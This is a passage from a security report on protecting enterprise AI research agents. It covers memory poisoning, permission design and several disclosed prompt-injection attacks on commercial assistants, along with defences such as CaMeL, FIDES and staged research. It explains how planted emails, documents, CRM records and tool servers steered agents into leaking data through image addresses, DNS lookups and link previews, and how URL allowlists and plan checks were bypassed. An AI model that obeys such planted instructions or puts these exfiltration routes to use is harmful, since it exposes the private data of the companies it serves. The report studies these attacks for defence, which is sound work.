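The exact expiry limit matters. A 60-day limit would remove any note from March before June, but with a 90-day limit, a note saved on 31 March would last until 29 June. The agent may also have copied the claim into a newer note. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one copy, even before the attacker revised the text. A copy should therefore keep the date and source of the original. The company could also give outsiders' claims a shorter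 limit than the analyst's own preferences, so that the agent keeps those preferences for longer.

Separate stores help most if a colleague did the March research. With a personal store for each employee, the note would never reach the analyst's comparison. Separating stores by project wouldn't help if both runs belong to the same battery project. The company could also separate entries by source, so that the agent loads the analyst's own preferences automatically but sees stored web claims only when it searches for them. Gadgil and colleagues recommend something similar, in which low-trust files can supply facts but can't override rules.

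Rollback is simple if someone knows when the bad entry arrived. Torres and colleagues restored a clean snapshot of the memory for each attack scenario. The analyst would probably find out much later, and restoring the snapshot from before the March run would delete everything the agent had saved since. Removing only the entries that came from C's page would keep the rest, but every copy of those entries would need a provenance label. The claim may also have reached a report on the shared drive, and rolling back the memory wouldn't change that report. Haiku's key-printing code stayed in a project file in the same way.

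For this analyst, the agent could sensibly keep only preferences she has approved, such as her report format, and research the suppliers afresh each time. The extra searches would take some time and money, but prices and delivery times from March would need checking in June anyway.

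## Permissions, connectors and human approval

Each connector signs in to a company system through an account, and that account's permissions limit what a successful injection can reach there. The agent can open whatever these accounts allow, even if it keeps no memory between runs.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent with user-delegated authority can open whatever the person asking the question can open. An agent with a service account uses it for every user, so the account needs access to everything any user might ask about. An agent can also have its own account, with permissions chosen for its job. Salesforce describes Agentforce, its platform for business agents, this way and tells customers to give the agent "its own account and the right permissions".

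Suppose the shared drive holds 200 supplier contracts. The purchasing analyst has permission to open three, with suppliers A, B and C, and an intern has permission to open none. Both ask their agents for the battery comparison, and both agents read the hostile quotation from supplier B.

| Authority | Contracts the analyst's agent can open | Contracts the intern's agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 3 | 0 |
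| A service account with access to the whole drive | 200 | 200 |
| The agent's own account, limited to suppliers' data sheets | 0 | 0 |

The service account lets the intern's agent read contracts that the intern has no right to see. B's injection could reach them, and the intern could get them just by asking. To prevent this, the software has to check that the person who asked has the right to see each result. The limited account avoids the problem, but the analyst would then have to compare the quotations with A's contract herself.

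A company can also combine the limits. If *U* is the set of records the user may open, *G* the set the agent's account may open and *T* the set the task needs, the narrowest arrangement lets the agent open only:

*U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

If the comparison needs only A's current price, narrow permissions can limit the agent to one of the 200 contracts. They protect the other 199, but they can't protect the one B wants, because the task requires it.

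When an agent acts with its user's permissions, the damage an attack can do depends on who runs the agent. The hostile ticket in the ServiceNow case was so effective because an administrator asked the agent to process it. Delegated access can also outlast the task. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder that let an attacker create an agent in an employee's name. The forged agent inherited access to the applications the employee had authorised, including email, cloud storage and Slack, and could keep operating long after the phishing attack that created it. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

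*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses granting a permission only when a task needs it and revoking it as soon as the task ends. The Forum calls this adaptive least privilege and lists it as an open research question, partly because it interferes with recurring tasks such as daily calendar updates. For an analyst who compares battery suppliers a few times a year, granting access to A's contract once per comparison would add very little work.

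### Permission to read a record and trust in its contents

The drive's permissions control who can open a file, but they don't establish who wrote it, whether its claims are true or whether the agent should follow any instructions in it. The analyst can open B's data sheet, so her agent can too, even though B wrote it.

Customer relationship management (CRM) systems, which store a company's contacts and sales, have the same gap. A company can restrict its CRM to the sales staff and still let anyone on the internet add a record through a web form. A single file can also be both confidential and untrusted. A's contract may be an example, because A's lawyers, who are outsiders, probably drafted part of it.

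The risk of injection depends on who wrote the text, but a company that trusts its drive and distrusts the web is sorting sources by where they are stored. Sorting them by author requires a record of where each file came from. Three attacks on widely used products show what can happen when outsiders' text is stored among internal records.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attack used an email sent by an outsider to an employee. According to Zenity, another security firm, the email entered Copilot's context and caused it to put sensitive content into the address of an image. The employee's program then requested the image automatically, which sent the data out.

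Copilot had a Content Security Policy, which limits the servers a page may load material from, but the EchoLeak attack went through a Microsoft domain that the policy trusted. Copilot works with the permissions of the employee who uses it, so the attack could reach that employee's mail and files but not anything colleagues hadn't shared with them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration.

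### GeminiJack

The GeminiJack flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, a Google product that searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When any employee's ordinary search later retrieved the text, Gemini carried out the instructions with that employee's permissions, according to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025). The route out for the data was again an image, which the employee's browser tried to load from the attacker's server.

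The security firm Noma showed the attack on video. SC Media reports that Noma told Google about the flaw in June 2025 and that the two companies had resolved it by November. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes it as a flaw that attackers could have exploited, not one they are known to have used.

Google did more than block images. Ticong reports in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise handles retrieved content and separated Vertex AI Search, an underlying search service, from the processes in which Gemini follows instructions. These changes address how hostile text gets in as well as how data gets out. But Noma says Google hasn't published the technical details, so customers can't tell how complete the separation is.

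### SalesBleed

Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Agentforce, on 24 September 2026. The entry point was Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns a response to a public web form into a CRM record, so an attacker could submit malicious instructions without an account. The record could go unnoticed until an employee asked Agentforce to process it. It stayed in the CRM afterwards, so Agentforce could follow the instructions again whenever someone made a request about that record.

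Noma had used the same entry point a year earlier in ForcedLeak, which sent data out through an expired domain that Salesforce's software still trusted. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of addresses that an agent's output may contain, but the entry point stayed open. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company as calling Trusted URLs a "defense-in-depth control" for use after an injection has succeeded.

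In SalesBleed, Zenity got past that list. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the check misread some domain endings and special sequences of characters. Agentforce could therefore return an image whose address contained CRM data, and the employee's browser requested the image from that address. A link posted in Slack also worked, because Slack contacted the address to build a preview. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the attack used the domain name system, which finds the server for a site's name. Looking up a name can leak any data it contains.

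Published accounts differ on whose permissions applied. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, says they were the agent's own, while Antipov says the agent stayed within the employee's rights. Only an agent with broader rights than the employee could expose records the employee couldn't open. In Zenity's test, the agent could read the accounts table as well as the leads. Zenity says an attacker could have used an injection to request anything the agent's record-query tool could reach.

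SalesBleed also included a phishing attack that leaked no data. Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking the employee or clearly showing who had started the action, so an outsider could use it to send phishing messages under the name of a trusted internal agent.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. It confirmed on 19 August that Salesforce had repaired the address check, and on 20 August that it had added a label naming the person behind each Slack message. By 21 September, 16 weeks after the report, Salesforce had completed the repair by also requiring the user's confirmation before posting. 三村 reports no known exploitation, so SalesBleed, like the other two, appears to be a demonstration.

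Both of Salesforce's repairs to its address check blocked a way for data to leave, but the agent still read form responses from strangers. PromptArmor points out that removing addresses from an agent's output covers only part of the risk, and that the agent's ability to call tools needs other defences, such as human approval.

### The lethal trifecta

In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called the attack of that name a "classic lethal trifecta" bug. He uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. EchoLeak, GeminiJack and SalesBleed depended on the same combination.

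This kind of data theft requires three things, and removing any one of them stops it. An agent without private data has nothing confidential to reveal. If no outsider's text reaches the model, no outsider can plant an instruction. And if the agent cannot send anything out, the data stays inside the company even when the model follows a planted instruction.

The argument also assumes that a model can't reliably distinguish instructions in the content it reads from instructions given by its user. A model that could always do so would be safe from injection even with all three capabilities. Current models resist most injection attempts, so the trifecta identifies agents that can leak data but doesn't predict how often they will.

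The argument applies only to attacks. An agent can also leak private data by mistake, for example by putting A's price into a search query. This requires access to the data and a way to send it out, but no untrusted content.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

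- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change stored state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with a fresh context partway through, the rule requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send nothing out. Zenity demonstrated why this matters with an attack on Salesforce Einstein. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how planted CRM records took effect when a sales representative asked a routine question, and rerouted customer contacts through the attacker's domains. An agent that can only edit the CRM cannot send data out itself, but its edits can make people send their mail to the wrong place. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce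 fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

### Three tests of the rules

Supplier C's invented battery measure can mislead an agent that satisfies both rules. Suppose the agent reads only the public web, has no private data and writes a report for the analyst. It has one of Willison's capabilities, or two if its searches count as external communication, and Meta's rule permits either. The report can still recommend the wrong supplier. Neither rule is meant to prevent this, but a company that treats "at most two" as proof that an agent is safe would miss content poisoning.

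The rules work for internal documents only if the company classifies those documents correctly. Suppose the analyst disconnects the mailbox and the web search but keeps the shared drive and a report that can load outside images. The drive also holds B's data sheets, which are untrusted, so the agent still has all three properties, in much the same arrangement as GeminiJack. Someone who classed everything on the drive as trusted would count only two and approve the design. Even deleting the data sheets wouldn't remove all the untrusted content if the contracts contain passages that the suppliers drafted.

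The full battery comparison needs the suppliers' documents, A's contract and live web searches. The company can satisfy the Rule of Two by finishing the web research in one session and opening the contract in a second that has no web access, as OpenAI recommends for sensitive data. But, as with fixed tasks, the agent then can't search the web to follow up on what it finds in the contract.

The second session still reads untrusted text because it receives the web findings. It stays within the rule only if its report can't load images and its other tools can't send anything out. Memory can also undermine the split. If the second session saves A's price and next month's web session loads that memory, the agent has all three properties again, even though each session looked acceptable on its own.

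The Frontier Model Forum suggests weaker measures for an email agent, such as letting it read mail only from trusted senders or send mail only to approved recipients. A list of trusted senders would help little here, because the company asked B for a quotation and would probably put B on the list. Restricting recipients is more useful, provided the restriction also covers web requests and search queries.

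### Third-party tool servers

Adding one outside Model Context Protocol server can supply two parts of the trifecta, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The server's operator writes the results that enter the model's context and receives the model's queries. The analyst's drive supplies the third part, private data.

In an example from OpenAI, a server offers only a search tool. The tool returns no results, just an instruction to include customer information in the next query to find more. The model includes it, and the server's operator reads the data from the query.

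The operator also writes the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does and what information to provide. The operator of a price-data server could write that the tool requires the buyer's current contract price to find comparable offers. This might be a genuine requirement, a sales tactic or an attack, and the model cannot reliably distinguish between them.

OpenAI advises developers to connect only MCP servers that they operate or have audited, but an operator can change a server after the audit. OpenAI lets an organisation's owners switch MCP on or off for the organisation or a project, but once it is on, individual developers choose the servers. A company that wants an approved list of servers therefore has to enforce it separately.

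According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers route outside tools through vetted directories but still let users add their own. A company can test an unlisted tool in a sandbox before giving it real data. The test can expose faults and crude attacks, but a hostile operator could behave well until real data arrives. The Forum also warns that the security of MCP's access controls depends on how carefully people implement them as well as on the protocol itself.

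Validating tool arguments, as OpenAI advises, gives stronger protection for narrow tasks. The company using the agent could make the price-data connector accept only a battery model number from a public catalogue. That would keep A's price out of the query, but the connector couldn't answer broader questions, such as which suppliers offer discounts on large orders.

### What a person needs to see before approving

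Supervision under the Rule of Two often means asking the analyst to approve an action. She can give informed consent only if she knows beforehand what the action will do, so approving a tool in general isn't enough.

| What the request should show | Example from the battery comparison |
|---|---|
| The exact action and recipient | A search query to the price-data company |
| All the data it will send, in readable form | The query contains A's price, €88.08 |
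| Where the data came from | The confidential contract on the shared drive |
| What prompted the action | B's emailed quotation |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, because the recipient will have the price |

The software has to fill in the details of an approval request from its own records, because hostile text in the model's context can influence any explanation the model writes. The software often can't be sure what prompted the action, since everything in the context can affect the output. Listing the documents by outsiders that the model had already read would at least warn the analyst that the idea may not have come from her. The software should also decode any encoded text, like the string in ShadowLeak, before showing it to her, or the request should fail.

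The timing of a warning or approval prompt matters as much as its content, because users get a false impression of control if data can leave first. Antipov notes that in SalesBleed, Agentforce could display a message that a security policy had blocked the content when the data had already left. He also mentions a September flaw in the coding tool Kiro, in which data could reach an attacker before the user pressed the button that allowed it.

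Approval also needs to cover the right actions. By default, OpenAI's API asks for approval of every call to an MCP server. Developers using its deep research models had to turn this off for the servers' search and fetch tools, because OpenAI considered human review less valuable for read-only actions. This reasoning holds only for servers that the enterprise already has good reason to trust.

### Approval fatigue

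Asking for approval less often has practical advantages. If the analyst took ten seconds to review each tool call, 40 requests would take less than seven minutes, but she would have to stay at her desk during a task she delegated to save time. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, and after approving 39 sensible searches, she may approve the fortieth request without reading it.

Research on other permission requests supports this concern. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Phone apps differ from research agents, but both ask people to judge a technical request while they are trying to do something else.

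Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This rate alone can't show whether users approved requests out of fatigue, because most requests may have deserved approval. Measuring fatigue would require mixing known harmful requests with ordinary ones and checking whether users catch fewer of the harmful ones as a session goes on. Nobody seems to have published such a test for enterprise research agents.

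The Frontier Model Forum also treats approval fatigue as an open question. It recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people who click through requests create only an "illusion of oversight". Reviewing every output is impractical when several agents work in parallel.

For the battery comparison, the software could run public searches without asking until the agent opens the contract, then require approval for any request that leaves the company. The analyst would see a few approval prompts, at the point where they matter most. The order of the work would then matter, because opening the contract first would make every later search subject to approval.

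A program can check some requests before they reach her. OpenAI suggests having another model examine each outgoing tool call and block or allow it. This can reduce the number of requests she has to review, but the checking model can also make mistakes because it reads text that an attacker may have shaped. A rule that blocks any query containing the exact contract price is more predictable, but a paraphrase such as "just under €90" would get past it.

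### Official guidance and the industry's

Official guidance on permissions is older than language-model agents. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the principle of least privilege, which limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their assigned tasks require. An agent that uses the analyst's account is such a process, so under this principle it should have access only to the files its task requires, rather than the whole drive.

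Text that a research agent reads can change what the agent tries to achieve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addressed this problem in December 2025, describing language models as inherently "confusable" deputies. It advised designers to limit the damage from prompt injection because they may never be able to prevent it completely, and said a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

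The Frontier Model Forum agrees that companies shouldn't rely on detecting injections, and lists NIST's catalogue among the frameworks still relevant to infrastructure. It goes further than least privilege by considering how capabilities combine, since two permissions can each be necessary for the task and still be dangerous together, as with access to A's contract and free-text web search. It also argues that established identity systems assume predictable software and a single user or machine behind each request, assumptions that don't hold for an agent that acts for the analyst after reading B's email.

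The Forum is more permissive than the British agency about whether to build such an agent at all. It says that prohibiting the full trifecta may help in higher-risk uses, and it leaves deployers to weigh security against usability. Its members sell the models these agents run on, so they have a commercial reason to prefer that answer. The company in the battery comparison has no such interest and can ask whether a live search after opening A's contract is worth the risk of B learning the price.

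## Separating the plan from the material it reads

The builder can prevent that search by having the agent decide on all its steps before it reads anything a supplier wrote. B's email then can't add a step, but it may still change what goes into those steps.

### Control flow and data flow

An agent's control flow is the steps it runs, their order and the conditions under which they run. Its data flow is the values that enter those steps. Suppose the analyst asks only for a list of this week's quotations. If B's email makes the agent open A's contract as well, B has changed the control flow. Now suppose she asks for a web search on the battery in B's quotation, and B's text makes the agent put something else in the query. The planned search still runs, so B has changed only the data flow.

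Plan-then-execute designs protect the control flow. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The model commits to two tool calls, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it makes either one. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the email's entire text. The design also doesn't help if the hostile text is in the request itself, for instance if the user pasted it from a website.

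In the more flexible code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to isolated models, but its steps are still fixed before it runs.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the 144 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests by whether a fixed plan can stop the attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan already contains every step the attacker needs. A fixed plan should therefore stop about two thirds of these attacks, and whether the rest succeed depends on which values reach the planned steps.

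### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", adds a check on those values. Debenedetti and colleagues built it on the dual-model pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to find the battery that appears in both A's contract and B's quotation, then search the web for independent tests of it. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

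1. The privileged model sees the request but neither document. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that reads both documents, extracts the battery's name and searches for tests.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the two documents and returns a name.
4. The interpreter stores the name with two tags. "Sources" records where it came from, and "Readers" records who may see it.
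5. Before the search runs, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If B's quotation contains a hidden instruction to return A's price instead of the battery's name, the program's steps stay the same. With only a fixed plan, the agent would then send the price to the search provider. CaMeL can block the search because the provider isn't among the contract's permitted readers. The same policy would also block the legitimate search, because CaMeL checks where a value came from, not what it contains, and the battery's name carries the same tags as the price.

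CaMeL guarantees that text read by the quarantined model can't give the privileged model instructions, and that tool calls run only if the policy allows them. These guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy, the tags and policies are correct, and the interpreter tracks every flow of data.

Garby and colleagues found two places where the tracking fails. The first is a conditional change. A program might change a variable only if A's price is below €90. Otherwise the variable stays the same and the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret, yet its unchanged value reveals that the price is at least €90. The second is the loop that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop runs outside the tracking, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Supplier B would struggle to exploit either leak, because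 the privileged model writes the program and never reads B's text. But CaMeL's guarantee still has gaps, and Debenedetti and colleagues call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as with the checks off. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but attacks rarely succeeded without them either. With one model, attacks worked in three of 141 unchecked runs on the pairs where the plan already contained the necessary steps. On these tasks, the checks therefore added little protection despite the large drop in completed runs.

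### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES also tracks where data came from, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, and it sees only part of each result. Every piece of data has a label that records its integrity (whether an outsider could have written it) and its confidentiality (who may read it). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels to work by Dorothy Denning in 1976.

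In the battery comparison, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's question | Trusted | Anyone |
| A page on C's site | Untrusted | Anyone |
| B's quotation | Untrusted | The company and B |
| A's contract, partly drafted by A's lawyers | Untrusted | The company and A |

When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

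readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A comparison of B's quotation with A's contract is therefore untrusted, and only the company may read it.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks the label of each field. If showing a field to the planner would make the planner's context untrusted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model, which returns an answer in a set format, such as yes or no. The planner can also open the variable, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts what it may do next.

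Ordinary software applies two rules before each tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if the choice of action and its arguments come from trusted data, though a builder can relax this for some arguments, such as the body of a message. The second protects confidentiality by allowing data to go only to recipients who may read it. The second rule also catches misdirected actions, because it keeps A's price out of a search query whether B's text or the agent's error would have put it there.

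Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the company's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Writing =ₚ for "looks the same to an outsider", the property requires that:

if *d*₁ =ₚ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₚ *g*(*d*₂)

This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public place, but an outsider may still infer information from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent opens one page on B's site when A's price is above €90 and another when it is below, B can learn which is the case, even though neither address contains the price. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this too. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after the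 agent has read a secret.

FIDES assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The assumption about tool descriptions would fail if the company connected a price-data server whose operator wrote a misleading one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

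| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four sets, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so the loss would probably be smaller with current models.

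Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. They did not count some attacks that AgentDojo scored as successes, including ones that changed a text without altering the agent's steps or leaking anything. That is reasonable for an agent that books hotels or makes payments, but in a research agent, changing a text can change the recommendation.

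### Extensions and attacks in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which labels every value and runs on software with a machine-checked proof. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori avoids much of the drop in completed tasks that CaMeL's checks cause, because its plan can mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use, a step called endorsement.

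Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking endorsement stopped the attack but also made some legitimate tasks impossible. Supplier B is in the same position as that attacker when it puts a false price in its own quotation, because the analyst has asked the agent to take B's price from that document.

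*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it expects. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks.

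Those branches also allowed a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a website's cookie notice. An attacker can make an advertisement look like such a notice, so the model reading the screen returns the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks it and opens the attacker's site. Every step is in the plan, but the attacker influences which steps run and where the agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies, partly because it is hard to write a rule about clicks when the same click can close a notice or open a hostile site.

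*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL's checks with temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. Software can then verify these rules before a run instead of only at each tool call.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Luo and colleagues object that such methods can't protect the direction of research, because a research agent's value comes from adjusting its plan to what it reads. They accept that the methods can protect actions outside the research, such as sending a report or calling a tool that changes data.

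Costa and colleagues' definitions make the objection more precise. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the sources contain *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works whatever the sources contain:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*

Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data independent because the agent can pass them on unread. Creating a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting is data dependent. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks in AgentDojo are data dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. With the checks on, FIDES's completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points in banking and 16.2 in Slack, but by only 4.5 in office and 9 in travel. The difference between task types may also help explain why Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's performance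 loss across AgentDojo as comparatively modest, while Garby and colleagues saw completion halve on the banking tasks alone.

In open-ended research, the agent's next steps depend even more on what it reads. The agent can plan for some surprises. For example, its plan can include asking a quarantined model whether a page mentions a recall and, if so, running a search written in advance. It can't plan this way for a problem nobody thought of, such as a fire at the factory that supplies all three battery makers.

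Making a plan flexible enough for any task can defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a loop in which the file's untrusted text determined which tool ran next. With the policy checks off, attackers succeeded in two runs by putting their own instructions in the file.

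A builder could answer Luo and colleagues by restricting the agent's side effects while leaving the direction of its research open. The agent could read whatever seemed useful, but software would let it save only preferences the analyst had approved and send the report only to her. This works for memory and mail, but not for web searches if the agent has already opened A's contract, because each search is both a research step and a message to someone outside the company.

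The answer works if the part of the agent that freely chooses searches has no private information to reveal. Outsiders can still influence that part's research, for example through agenda seeding, but they can't use that influence to obtain the contract.

### A public stage, then a private one

In staged research, the agent finishes its web research before any model opens the company's files. In OpenAI's developer guide, the developer first sends a request with web search on and the private tool server disconnected, then a second request with the server connected and web search off. OpenAI wrote the guide for the deep research models, which have since been retired, but the method only requires control over the tools in each request, so it should work with other models.

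The guide presents staging as an option that the developer has to enforce. It doesn't specify how findings should pass from one request to the next. It recommends strict formats for tool arguments but doesn't mention them for these findings, which could carry a hostile instruction from a web page into the private stage. OpenAI gives no figures on how much staging reduces leaks or how much it harms the research.

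Staging can give the company's files the stronger protection that Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive for a general agent. The agent makes all its web requests before any model reads the contract, so the contract can't affect them, even through the agent's choice of pages. This holds only if the public stage starts with a new context and loads no memory from earlier private runs.

The analyst's question still reaches the public stage. If she writes that the company pays €88.08 to A and wants a better offer, the price can appear in a search. An automatic rewriting step could make this more likely. For example, OpenAI's sample prompt for rewriting requests tells the model to include every detail the user gave. Even a carefully worded question reveals that someone is comparing A, B and C.

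### The nine paths again

In the single-context version of the battery comparison, web pages, mail and supplier documents could each influence a web address the agent composed, a memory entry and the recommendation, so there were nine exposed paths. Suppose that in the staged version, only the private stage reads mail and the drive, writes to memory and makes the recommendation.

| Design | Paths open to injected instructions | Paths open to misleading content | Paths that can carry company files out |
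|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Two stages, free-text notes | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Two stages, fixed fields | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Staging prevents mail and supplier documents from influencing the web addresses the agent composes and opens, because the private stage can't open web addresses. Web pages can still influence an address in the public stage. C's site could lead the agent to open an address that C controls, but the agent's context would contain only the question and other public material.

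With free-text notes, a web page can still influence memory and the recommendation, because an instruction in the notes may reach the private stage. If the notes contain only fixed fields, like those of an isolated reader, they can't carry an instruction to that stage. The page can still influence memory and the recommendation through a false value, such as a wrong delivery time. That value can come from misleading content or from an instruction that the public stage obeys.

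The remaining four paths run from mail and supplier documents to memory and the recommendation. B's hostile email and A's contract still share a context in the private stage, so B can try to distort the ranking or plant a note for later runs. A label check could close the memory paths by letting the agent save only values that came from the analyst.

The zeros in the last column are for a plain-text report that loads nothing from the web, as in the original count. The private stage could still write A's price into a link for the analyst to click, so the software should also reject any link to a page that the public stage didn't retrieve.

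### Research that the order rules out

Public-first research works only when the analyst can choose the search terms without consulting the private files.

| Task | Possible with the public stage first? |
|---|---|
| Compare published prices and delivery times with A's contract | Yes |
| Find safety recalls that affect the battery model named in A's contract | Yes, if the public stage collects all of A's recalls |
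| Investigate the subcontractors listed in A's contract | No, because the names are in the contract |
| Follow up an unexpected claim in B's email | No, because the public stage has already ended |
| Look up each company in a confidential customer list | No, because the list supplies the search terms |

Collecting more than is needed and selecting later, as with the recalls, works well when the public list is short. The private stage makes the selection, so nobody outside learns which battery the company buys. But the agent has to read more pages, and each one could bring in misleading content. The method doesn't work for the subcontractors, because the public stage can't collect information on every company that A might employ.

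OpenAI recommends doing web research before opening private data, but that order alone can't prevent the leak in its example. An agent opens a sales lead's record in the company's customer database and then searches the web for background on the lead's employer. A hostile page in the results contains an instruction to include the record in the next search. The agent can't do the web research first, because it needs the record to know which employer to look up. Code could extract the employer's name and pass only that to a separate stage that searches the web. The search provider would learn that the company is interested in that employer, but wouldn't receive the lead's name or email address.

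The analyst can do the same by hand when the private stage turns up something unexpected. She reads its report, decides what she is willing to disclose and starts a new public stage with a question she writes herself. If A's contract lists two subcontractors, she can ask about both by name without mentioning A or the price. This takes a few minutes for a battery comparison, but it would be impractical for a sales team with thousands of leads.
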